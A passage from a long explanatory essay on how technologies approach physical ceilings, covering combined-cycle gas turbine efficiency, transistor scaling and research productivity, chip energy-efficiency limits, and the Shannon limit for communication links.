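Even a perfect lamp would save less than a tenth of what the move from the bulb to the fluorescent tube saved.

Market data also point to a slowdown. The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025) uses the European Union's register of lighting products, 98.5% of which are now LEDs. The share of products above 210 lumens per watt grew from 0.07% in April 2022 to 1.0% in November 2025, while more than half of all products remained below 110. However, these figures are weak evidence of a ceiling because they reflect what manufacturers choose to sell. Makers of household bulbs have accepted lower efficacy to cut prices, and other manufacturers have done so to produce light that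 they consider healthier. Governments have also sharply reduced research funding since about 2023, and Samsung decided in 2024 to stop making LED chips for general lighting. These conditions would probably have slowed progress even if LEDs had been far from the ceiling.

The average lamp still has much more room to improve than the best one. The alliance estimates that the world average rose from 48 lumens per watt in 2005 to around 100 in 2025. Demand for light doubled over the same period, so electricity use for lighting hardly changed.

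### Why hotter gas makes a better power station

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which turn a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and a generator. The exhaust is still hot enough to boil water, and a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam for a second turbine. If the gas turbine turns a share G of the fuel's energy into electricity, and the steam side turns a share S of the remaining heat into electricity, the whole plant achieves

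efficiency = G + (1 − G) × S

With G at 43% and S at 37%, for example, the plant reaches 64%. Each extra percentage point from the gas turbine leaves less heat for the steam, so with S unchanged the plant gains only 0.63 of a point.

Temperature matters because no engine can turn all of its heat into work. The physical ceiling, named after the French engineer Sadi Carnot, is

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of surroundings / temperature of heat supplied)

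with both temperatures in kelvin. If the surroundings are at 15°C, heat supplied at 650°C allows at most 69%, heat at 1,150°C allows 80% and heat at 1,600°C allows 85%. Roughly equal increases in temperature therefore raise the ceiling by 11 points and then by only 5.

Real turbines can't reach even these figures, because burning fuel heats the gas gradually, from the temperature at which air leaves the compressor up to the peak. If those temperatures are 480°C and 1,600°C, the effective average temperature is about 956°C, and the efficiency ceiling drops from 85% to about 77%. Lowering the peak to 1,430°C with the same compressor would reduce the ceiling by only about another 1.3 percentage points.

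### From 17% to 64%

The first gas turbine to generate electricity for public supply, at Neuchâtel in Switzerland in 1939, was 17% efficient. Turbomachinery International's *Combined cycles looking back looking ahead* puts the efficiency of the earliest combined-cycle plants at 32% in 1961. The table shows later records, with gas temperatures where known.

| Year | Plant or machine | Efficiency | Gas temperature |
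|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Neuchâtel, gas turbine only | 17% | Below 650°C |
| 1961 | Earliest combined cycle | 32% | Not known |
| Late 1970s | Large industrial turbines | Not known | About 1,150°C |
| 2003 | Baglan Bay, Wales | About 60% | 1,430°C |
| 2011 | Irsching, Germany | 60.75% | About 1,590°C |
| 2016 | Düsseldorf, Germany | About 61.5% | Not known |
| 2018 | Nishi-Nagoya, Japan | 63.08% | Not known |
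| 2024 | Keadby 2, England | 64.18% | Not known |

The efficiency figures are not all comparable. Those for Irsching (*Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant*, 2011) and Düsseldorf (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record*) are net of the electricity each plant uses. The Nishi-Nagoya figure (GE, 2018) is gross, so it is somewhat higher than a net figure would be. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* doesn't specify whether the Keadby figure is net or gross. Modern Power Systems reports that the Keadby figure came from on-site tests, which outside companies evaluated after correcting the results to standard air conditions.

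It is also uncertain when plants passed 60% efficiency. *High-temperature materials increase efficiency of gas power plants* credits Baglan Bay, where General Electric installed its 9H turbine in 2003. *Étude on Gas Turbine Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2015) reports that the US Department of Energy set a 60% target in 1992 for 2000, and that an actual plant took another decade to reach it. The Baglan Bay figure may be a design rating rather than a test result.

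The slowdown is large enough to see despite these problems. Between 1961 and 2011 the record rose by almost 29 percentage points, or 5.8 per decade. Between 2011 and 2024 it rose by 3.4 points, or 2.6 per decade, which may be too high if the Keadby figure is gross. But progress hasn't stopped. The 2015 study found little support in existing technology for a target of 65%, and nine years later Keadby 2 was less than one point below it.

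### Keeping the blades alive

Manufacturers can make gas turbines more efficient by increasing the airflow or the pressure ratio, but raising the gas temperature is the most common method and the most technically challenging, according to ASME's *A New Era for Natural Gas Turbines*. It is difficult because the blades just behind the burner spin fast enough for the load to slowly stretch the hot metal, a process called creep, and the gas around them is now hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloys.

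Better alloys brought the early gains. Ordinary cast metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperature it tends to creep and crack along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers reduced this problem by growing each turbine blade as a single crystal. Decades earlier, tungsten lamp filaments had broken at crystal boundaries that ran across the wire, and lamp makers solved the problem by giving the metal a fibrous structure.

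Jet engines used single-crystal blades first. Power-station turbine blades can be ten times larger and weigh up to 20 kilograms, and developing materials that worked at that size took more than a decade of research. The 9H turbine had the largest single-crystal blades in the world at the time, and they allowed a gas temperature more than 100 degrees higher than in the most efficient earlier plants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Technology Successes* lists these blades among the results of the department's turbine programme, along with thermal barrier coatings, thin ceramic layers that slow heat flow into the metal.

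Blade cooling has contributed more to the rise in gas temperature than either alloys or coatings. The turbine sends some of the compressor's air through channels inside the blades and out of small holes, forming a cooler film over the surface. This allows the blades to survive, but it offsets part of the benefit of the hotter gas, because the compressor has to do work on air that bypasses the burner, and that air dilutes the hot gas when it leaves the blades.

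According to Turbomachinery International's *Modern gas turbine combined cycle*, the gas in an air-cooled machine cools by about 200°F (110°C) between the end of the burner and the first rotating blades. In the 9H design, which cooled its blades with steam in a closed circuit, the drop was only about 80°F (45°C). By the calculation above, that 65°C difference raises the ceiling by about half a percentage point. Steam cooling made the machine more complicated, though, and the later record plants in the table returned to air cooling. Ol'khovskii (2016), in *Combined cycle plants*, notes that engineers had also tested water cooling some fifty years earlier and run into fundamental difficulties.

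The drop along the turbine also makes reported temperatures harder to compare. The 1,430°C at Baglan Bay is the temperature of the gas reaching the rotating blades. Turbomachinery International's *Latest combined cycle plants* (2012) gives 2,900°F (1,590°C) for the Irsching machine, but this may be the temperature of the gas leaving the burner. If so, the blades at Irsching met gas at about 1,480°C, only some 50 degrees hotter than at Baglan Bay.

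Air pollution also limits temperature. In a hot flame, nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. The reaction speeds up sharply above roughly 1,500°C. Manufacturers limit it by mixing the fuel with plenty of air before it burns, which dilutes the flame and prevents hot spots. Hotter gas at the turbine leaves less room for dilution, and air used to cool the metal isn't available for the flame. A designer who raises the temperature must therefore burn the fuel more evenly, remove the pollution from the exhaust, or accept a smaller increase.

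### What the last percentage points are worth

The fuel energy a plant needs per unit of electricity is one divided by its efficiency. At 40% it burns 2.5 units of fuel energy, and at 60% it burns 1.67, a saving of one third. Going from 60% to 64% cuts this to 1.56, a saving of 6.25%. This step is a fifth as large in percentage points (4 instead of 20) but saves only about an eighth as much fuel, because the plant already burns less. Going from 64% to the 77% ceiling calculated above would save about another 0.26 units, less than a third of what the step from 40% to 60% saved.

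A small gain in efficiency can still be worth a lot of money. Keadby 2 produces about 849 megawatts of electricity. At 60% efficiency it would burn fuel at a rate of 1,416 megawatts, and at 64.18% it burns 1,324. The 92-megawatt difference saves about 800 gigawatt-hours of gas over a year at full power. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to pursue gains that look negligible on a chart of efficiency against time.

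It is harder to establish whether those gains have become more expensive, because manufacturers don't appear to publish the development cost of each percentage point. *High-temperature materials* gives a cost of $500 million for building the 9H turbine, but doesn't separate research from construction or compare it with earlier machines. Without such figures, nobody can calculate research productivity for gas turbines as they can for oil refining with Enos's data. Progress per year has slowed, but the record doesn't show how much of the slowdown comes from physics and how much from a change in effort.

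### Changing the principle and refining it

Luminous efficacy rose more than 2,000-fold from the candle to the best LEDs, and each of the largest gains came with a new technology. Hot filaments replaced flames, electrical discharges in gas replaced filaments, and semiconductors replaced both. Each successor arrived while the older lamp could still improve somewhat, so the best efficacy available kept rising after each type had levelled off. Some of the jumps in Sood and colleagues' data also came from new technologies, although many occurred within a single technology.

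Gas turbines underwent one comparable change, when engineers added the steam cycle. According to Ol'khovskii, progress since then has mostly come from hotter gas, better aerodynamics and better air cooling within the same simple cycle. Efficiency rose less than fourfold from 1939 to 2024.

The difference also reflects how much room each technology had to improve, as well as the choice of strategy. A candle gives about one four-thousandth of the light that a lossless white lamp would give from the same power, so later technologies could improve on it about 4,000-fold. A power station that starts at 17% efficiency can improve at most sixfold, whatever principle it uses.

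The limit of about 414 lumens per watt comes from the human eye, so it would also apply to any successor to the LED that had to produce white light of the same quality. The 77% ceiling for a gas turbine, by contrast, applies only to engines that turn heat into work at the temperatures assumed above. Fuel cells aren't subject to that ceiling because they produce electricity from fuel without burning it, but they haven't yet replaced gas turbines in large power stations. Even a perfect fuel cell would produce only about 1.6 times as much electricity as Keadby 2 from the same amount of fuel.

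## Transistors: the rising cost of each further gain in density

Transistors, the electronic switches that make up a computer chip, have had far more room to improve than power stations. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Between 1971 and 2014 the number doubled about every two years, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Each doubling took more research than the one before, although chips were still far from the physical limits of computing.

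### How shrinking once paid for itself

A transistor controls the current through a strip of silicon, the channel, by means of the voltage on an electrode next to it, the gate. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and cut its voltage by the same factor. To switch the transistor, the circuit has to charge the gate, and the energy this takes is proportional to

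capacitance × voltage²

The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls by a factor of s, and the square of the voltage falls by s². The energy per switch is proportional to the product of the two, so it falls by s³. Electrons have less far to travel, so the transistor can switch s times as often. Its power, the energy per switch times the number of switches per second, falls by s². The transistor's area also falls by s², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. The chip holds s² times as many transistors, each running s times as fast, and needs no better cooling.

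The table shows one generation of this process, known as Dennard scaling, with s at about 1.4. The last column shows what happens if engineers shrink the transistor and speed it up by the same amount but can't lower the voltage.

| | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.4 |
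| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | Unchanged |
| Power per square millimetre | Unchanged | × 2 |

After five generations at constant voltage, each square millimetre would give off 32 times as much heat. Chipmakers ran into this problem in the early 2000s.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks. The gate holds back electrons with an energy barrier, but heat gives a few of them enough energy to get over it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and the gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold is at best

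(kT / q) × ln 10

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature in kelvin and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature this comes to about 60 millivolts. Because the limit depends only on temperature, no choice of material or shape can improve on it in a transistor that works this way. Cooling a chip with liquid nitrogen would bring the figure down to about 15 millivolts, but the refrigeration takes energy too.

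Because of this limit, a transistor running at a lower supply voltage must either switch more slowly or leak more current when it is off. To keep the transistor fast, its threshold, the gate voltage at which it turns on, has to fall along with the supply voltage. Each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold increases the leakage tenfold, so lowering it from 0.36 volts to 0.18 increases the leakage a thousandfold.

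Leakage was negligible when transistors were large, but it grew as they shrank. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that it amounted to 0.01% of the power used for switching when chip features measured 1 micrometre, and about 10% when they measured 0.1 micrometres. (CMOS is the standard chip technology, which uses complementary pairs of transistors.) Chipmakers responded by holding the supply voltage near 1 volt, and they have lowered it only to about 0.7 volts in the two decades since. Clock speeds, which had climbed for decades, levelled off at a few gigahertz. The number of calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years afterwards.

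### Improvements that work once

Chipmakers kept improving transistors by changing their materials and shape. In 2003 Intel began selling chips made with strained silicon, in which neighbouring materials stretch or squeeze the crystal in the channel so that charge moves through it more easily. The transistor then carries more current at the same voltage.

By that time the insulating layer of silicon dioxide between gate and channel was about five atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. In 2007 Intel replaced it with a compound of hafnium. The new insulator has a higher dielectric constant, so a layer thick enough to prevent most tunnelling gives the same capacitance.

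In a flat transistor, the gate controls only the silicon directly beneath it, so current can leak along a deeper path. In 2011 Intel introduced a channel that stands up from the surface as a thin fin, with the gate on three sides. Ho and colleagues illustrate the reduction in leakage with the H100, an AI processor that Nvidia released in 2022, which has 80 billion transistors and uses about 700 watts. Leakage alone would come to 520 watts if each transistor leaked as much as a typical flat one, but about 0.01 watts at the leakage researchers have measured in good fins.

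In the newest transistors, the gate completely surrounds the channel, which is now a stack of several flat ribbons. Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies* calls its version RibbonFET and says that one stack carries as much current as several fins in less space. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, started volume production of a similar design at the end of 2025. Surrounding the channel gives the gate more control over it, which helps most at low voltage. At about 0.5 volts, Intel reports clock frequencies around 30% higher than in its designs with fins. The 60-millivolt limit still applies, but these transistors come closer to it.

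Intel has also moved the power wires to the back of the chip. Until now they shared the layers above the transistors with the signal wires, which left less room for each. Intel says the change lets designers fill as much as 10% more of the area with circuits and raises performance by up to 4% at the same power.

Finally, manufacturers put more silicon into each package. A single chip can be no larger than a reticle, the area a lithography machine can expose at once. According to TSMC (2026), the company now joins chips in packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 for 2028, with about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. It also stacks processor chips on top of one another. Both methods let a package hold more transistors even if transistors stop shrinking. However, the customer has to pay for the extra silicon, and in a stack, heat from the lower chips has to escape through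 the upper ones.

Engineers could apply Dennard scaling again every generation, but most of its replacements offer one large gain and only refinements afterwards. For example, a gate that already surrounds the channel can't surround it any further, and power wires can move to the back of the wafer only once. To keep up the old pace, engineers would have to invent a change of this size for every generation.

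### Why a node name is no longer a length

Chipmakers sell their manufacturing processes in generations called nodes. The names once roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip, but they are now brand names. RCR Wireless' *Research note* describes Intel 7 as a 10-nanometre process and Intel 4 as a 7-nanometre one. The "A" in Intel 18A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so the name suggests 1.8 nanometres.

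Measurements in Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* show that Intel's process names have little to do with size. The distance from one gate to the next is 50 nanometres in Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A. The spacing of the lowest layer of wires widened from 30 nanometres in Intel 3 to 32 in 18A. If the names were lengths, going from 3 nanometres to 1.8 would have raised density 2.8-fold.

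The real increase in density is about 1.3-fold, and it comes from a shorter standard cell, the block of a few transistors from which designers build logic circuits. In Intel's high-performance version, the cell's height fell from 240 nanometres to 180. Multiplying the height by the gate spacing, which is 50 nanometres in both processes, gives 12,000 square nanometres for the older process and 9,000 for 18A. Ribbons and back-side power wires both make a shorter cell possible, so 18A's density gain comes more from rearranging the parts than from shrinking them.

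### What the newest processes add

The next table lists the gains manufacturers claim for recent and planned processes, each compared with an earlier process. The N2 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*, and the production date for 14A comes from Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year*. A designer can take the full gain in speed, the full saving in power, or part of each.

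| Process | Compared with | Volume production | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3E | N5 | 2023 | 1.6× (logic) | +20% | −30% or more |
| TSMC N2 | N3E | Late 2025 | 1.15× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| TSMC A16 | N2P, an improved N2 | 2026 or 2027 | Up to 1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | 2028 | About 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| TSMC A13 | A14 | 2029 | 1.06× | Not given | Not given |
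| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | Under way | 1.3× | Up to +18% | −38% |
| Intel 14A | 18A | 2028 | 1.3× | +15–20% | −25–35% |

The figures for A16, A14, A13 and 14A are targets. TSMC's website still lists A16 as ready for production in 2026, while TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that volume production has slipped to 2027. Density is hard to compare between rows because manufacturers sometimes count only logic circuits and sometimes a typical mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits, which shrinks less.

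For logic alone, TSMC claims density gains of 1.6-fold from N5 to N3E, 1.2-fold from N3E to N2P, and slightly more than 1.2-fold from N2 to A14. N2 and N2P have the same layout rules, so these gains can be multiplied, giving about 2.3-fold between 2020, when N5 entered production, and 2028, when A14 is due. Doubling every two years would have increased density 16-fold over the same period.

Energy efficiency improves somewhat faster. With the savings from the same three steps combined, a 2028 chip does about 2.7 times as much computation per joule as a 2020 chip running at the same speed, which is a doubling every five and a half years. For chips to keep doubling their efficiency every 2.7 years, about half of the progress has to come from outside the manufacturing process, for example from better circuit designs or calculations with fewer digits.

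### Memory cells that hardly shrink

Processors keep the data they use most often in memory on the chip. Each bit of this memory takes a cell of six transistors, which manufacturers already pack as tightly as they can. The two halves of a cell also have to match closely, and smaller transistors vary more from one to the next.

According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's memory cells covered about 0.021 square micrometres in both N5 and N3E, while logic became 1.6 times denser. The cell shrank to about 0.0175 square micrometres in N2, so memory became only 1.2 times denser between 2020 and 2025, while logic density nearly doubled. Intel's cell shrank from 0.024 square micrometres in Intel 4 to 0.021 in 18A, the size TSMC had reached in 2020.

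Shrinking the logic on a chip also raises its overall density less when the memory doesn't shrink too. If a chip's area is split equally between logic and memory, and only the logic becomes 1.6 times denser, the chip shrinks to 81% of its former area and its overall density rises only 1.23-fold. Memory then takes up 62% of the smaller chip, so the same improvement in logic would raise overall density even less the next time.

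### Machines, factories and wafers

*Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports that the most advanced lithography machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55, weigh 165 tons and cost about $380 million each. That is roughly twice the price of a standard extreme ultraviolet machine. In July 2026 Intel confirmed that it was using one to print some layers of commercial laptop processors.

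By the Rayleigh formula, raising the numerical aperture from the standard 0.33 to 0.55 makes the smallest feature 1.67 times finer but cuts the depth of focus to about a third. A machine with the larger aperture can print in one exposure what an older machine can do only in several, so whether it is worth its price depends on how many steps it saves. Intel and TSMC have judged this differently. Intel plans to rely on the new machines for its 14A process, and has said that a 14A wafer will cost more than an 18A one (Killian, 2025, *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool*). TSMC plans to make A12 and A13 without them in 2029.

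Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars. TSMC said in 2024 that it would spend more than $65 billion on its first three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each, though building in the United States costs more than in Taiwan. MarketBeat's *TSMC’s Price Hikes Could Show Which AI Chip Stocks Have Real Pricing* puts the company's total capital spending for 2026 at $62 to $64 billion. By industry estimates, designing one complex chip for the newest processes costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for software and for checking the design before manufacture.

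MarketBeat, an investment site, also gives a price of about $30,000 for a wafer made with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, 50% more than for the 3-nanometre generation. If that is right, the price per transistor has risen by 25 to 30%, because the new wafer holds only 1.15 to 1.2 times as many transistors. For most of the history of Moore's Law, new processes made transistors cheaper.

Wafer prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of making a wafer, however, because demand for AI chips lets TSMC charge more. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that prices will also rise in 2027 for older processes. Those processes haven't become harder to run, so at least part of the increase must have other causes. The price of a lithography machine is better evidence that each further gain costs more, because the buyer is paying for a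 specific improvement in resolution.

A chip's price matters more to many buyers than its efficiency. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. At those prices, a new process that halved the chip's power consumption would save $1,500 over five years, and a 5% rise in its price would cancel the saving.

### How many researchers a doubling takes

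Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured chip research separately from chip prices, which also reflect materials, machines and profit. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world, including companies that no longer exist, such as Fairchild. They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it rises only when spending grows faster than graduate pay.

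To measure progress, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant 35% a year. This is the continuously compounded rate for a doubling every two years, equivalent to a 41% increase from one year to the next.

Research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity, the percentage gain in density per unit of effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, declining 6.8% a year and halving about every ten years.

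Large firms also do research unrelated to transistors, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation using different rules for whose spending to count.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Each firm's spending, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| As above, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
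| All spending by semiconductor firms, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel alone, scaled by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% |

Most of the increase in the figure for Intel alone reflects the company's growth rather than the technology, because Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research. The range from 8-fold to 26-fold is a fairer measure of the uncertainty.

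Part of the fall in research productivity could come from duplication, if more researchers means more people working on the same idea. Bloom and colleagues test this by assuming that output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.75. An 18-fold increase in researchers then counts as only about a ninefold increase in useful effort, which halves the estimated fall but leaves it large. They also acknowledge that the fall would look too steep if they had missed some early research. Knowledge borrowed from other fields would have the opposite effect, because it would make chip researchers look more productive than they were.

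The decline in research productivity looks milder when measured per doubling of density. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times over the period, and each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. An industry can afford that for a long time if its sales grow quickly, as chipmakers' sales did. Economists disagree about whether a constant percentage gain is the right unit of progress.

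The data stop in 2014, and the measured growth since then depends on how one counts transistors. By TSMC's figures for logic density, growth between 2020 and 2028 is about 10% a year on the same continuous scale. Even if the industry had employed no more researchers than in 2014, its research productivity would then be less than a third of what it was that year. Growth looks faster when transistors are counted per package. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100 two years earlier, but Nvidia achieved this mainly by joining two very large chips.

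### Two ceilings on energy efficiency

The energy efficiency of computation has a ceiling, but transistor counts have no obvious one, since a manufacturer can always add another chip. Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch estimated a practical ceiling on efficiency for chips of the present kind. Their estimate assumes digital logic, electric charge as the carrier of information, memory separate from the processor, and circuits that turn their stored energy into heat each time they switch.

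They found that leakage would contribute little in a well-designed chip and concentrated on two costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

For each quantity they chose a range of values that future engineers might achieve.

| Quantity | Today | Assumed range at the ceiling |
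|---|---|---|
| Energy to switch, in joules | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ per logic gate | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ per transistor |
| Wire capacitance, in picofarads per centimetre | 2 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Wire length per transistor, in nanometres | About 240 | 12.5 to 190 |
| Supply voltage | About 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Transistors switched and wires charged per operation | Not given | 30 to 3,000 |

The lower end of the last row comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any moment. The upper end also allows for the control circuits that a real processor needs.

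Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, but on 16-bit numbers, and the energy for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. Correcting for this difference by a factor of 16 puts the ceiling at about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so a ceiling at 40 times or 1,000 times would not be surprising.

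Much of the uncertainty comes from the voltage, because the energy in the wires depends on its square. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy 49-fold, while going to 0.6 would cut it by about a quarter. In theory, a circuit could still work at 36 millivolts. But a transistor's current changes tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so at 36 millivolts it would carry only four times as much current when on as when off, and error correction would probably cancel the saving. Other researchers cited by Ho and colleagues put the best voltage near 0.2 volts, or the practical minimum at 0.5. The effect that ended Dennard scaling therefore also determines much of the remaining room for improvement.

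Wires have improved very little. Their capacitance per centimetre stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, and the industry's roadmap projects no reduction over the following 15 years. Moving data already takes more energy than calculating with it. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, while calculating with it takes around 0.15. Stacked memory reduces the energy needed to fetch data by shortening the path.

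The physical ceiling is much higher. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one, so the computer's entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much, which they do as heat. At 300 kelvin the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor of ln 2, but the difference hardly matters for their result.) Even the most economical logic gate in their survey uses about 35,000 times as much each time it switches.

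Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, expresses the limit in operations per joule. It assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so efficiency could still improve by a factor of three million.

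A reliable computer of the present kind could not run at Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. Heat can flip a stored bit by lifting it over the energy barrier between its two states, and the chance of this on each attempt is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance would be one half. Transistors in a chip like the H100 switch about 10¹⁹ times a second in total, so keeping errors below one a year requires a barrier of about 61 kT, nearly 90 times Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues likewise allow a factor of 10 to 100 for reliability.

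Present circuits turn all of this stored energy into heat. Reversible circuits would recover most of it, and Landauer's limit would not apply to their calculations because they avoid erasing bits. They would be a successor technology with its own ceiling, but nobody has yet built a reversible circuit that competes with ordinary chips.

If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the practical ceiling about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s. At that rate, a three-million-fold improvement would take 58 years.

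### Rising costs far below the ceiling

On a logistic curve, research productivity is proportional to the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. A technology at one two-hundredth of its ceiling should have lost 0.5% of its original research productivity, and one at a three-millionth should have lost almost none. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate is that research productivity for chips had fallen 94% by 2014, when chips were even further from both ceilings.

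The comparison isn't exact, because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, while the two ceilings concern energy. A ceiling on density would be a closer match. Ho and colleagues infer from the size of atoms and of the smallest workable gates that a transistor could be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. Gates in 3-nanometre-class processes are spaced 48 nanometres apart, so if everything else shrank in proportion, the same area could hold between 10 and 370 times as many transistors. At the low end of that range, these processes would be at a tenth of the density ceiling, where a logistic technology would have lost only 10% of its research productivity.

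Closeness to these ceilings therefore can't explain most of the rise in research costs, at least if progress follows a logistic curve. Some physical limits mattered long before transistors neared these ceilings. The 60-millivolt limit ruled out the cheapest way to improve transistors while they could still shrink a great deal, and each replacement took years of separate research.

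## Communication links: where capacity came from near the Shannon limit

Transistors became harder to improve while they were still far below their ceilings. By contrast, engineers brought communication links close to a mathematical ceiling decades ago, yet radio networks and optical fibres have kept carrying more data.

### Shannon's formula

In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved that every noisy link has a maximum rate at which it can carry data without errors. For a signal of limited power in ordinary random noise, the maximum is

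C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range the signal occupies. S is the power of the received signal, and N is the power of the noise in the same frequency range. Engineers usually give the ratio S/N in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB means the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, and 1 dB is a factor of about 1.26.

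Transmitters approach this limit by adding redundant bits that let the receiver correct errors. The best codes come within a small fraction of a decibel of the limit on very long blocks of data, and everyday equipment comes within a few decibels.

The table shows what an engineer can still gain on a link that starts at 20 dB.

| Change | S/N | Capacity, in bits per second per hertz of original bandwidth | Gain |
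|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.66 | |
| Recover 1 dB | 126 | 6.99 | 5% |
| Double the power | 200 | 7.65 | 15% |
| Double the bandwidth at the same power | 50 | 11.34 | 70% |
| Double both | 100 | 13.32 | 100% |

Doubling the bandwidth doubles the noise, because noise spreads across all frequencies, so the same signal power gives half the signal-to-noise ratio. Capacity per hertz depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so it falls by only about one bit per second, while the number of hertz doubles. Dividing the same power between two separate paths, such as two fibres, has the same effect, raising capacity by 70%. A better code can close only the remaining gap to the Shannon limit, which is about a decibel.

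Extra bandwidth brings diminishing returns too. With the power fixed, even unlimited bandwidth would raise the capacity of this link only about 22-fold. At that point each bit would need a received energy of kT ln 2, the same as Landauer's limit for erasing a bit. That limit depends only on temperature. Shannon's C is closer to a practical ceiling, because it is fixed only for a given bandwidth, power and noise.

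### A millionfold growth in wireless capacity

Martin Cooper, who led Motorola's development of the first handheld mobile phone, observed that wireless capacity had doubled every 30 months for about a century. In *Femtocell Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Andrews and Gatherer (2008) calculate that this amounts to roughly a millionfold increase since 1957, and break it down as follows. The last column converts each factor into doublings.

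| Source of growth | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cells and shorter distances | 1,600 | 10.6 |
| More spectrum | 25 | 4.6 |
| Dividing the spectrum into narrower channels | 5 | 2.3 |
| Better modulation | 5 | 2.3 |

Engineers increased capacity by a factor of 25 by using each hertz more efficiently. All of that gain came from narrower channels and improvements in modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to represent bits. Smaller cells produced more than half of the doublings in capacity.

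The breakdown is only a rough guide. Chandrasekhar and colleagues quote Cooper for the rate of doubling but give no source for the four factors, which are round numbers that multiply to exactly one million. The same mix also can't explain the whole century. According to Dyna LLC's *Martin Cooper Inventor and Father of the Cell Phone*, a page from Cooper's own company, the doubling began around 1900. At that rate, capacity would have grown about seven-million-fold by 1957, decades before the first cellular networks.

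### How smaller cells reuse the spectrum

Early mobile telephone systems covered a whole city from one tall transmitter, and most couldn't serve more than about 250 subscribers, according to American Heritage's *cell phone revolution*. In December 1947, two Bell Labs engineers, Ring and Young, proposed dividing the area into hexagonal cells (IEEE ComSoc, *happy anniversary mobile phone*). Each cell would have its own low-power transmitter, and cells far enough apart could use the same frequencies.

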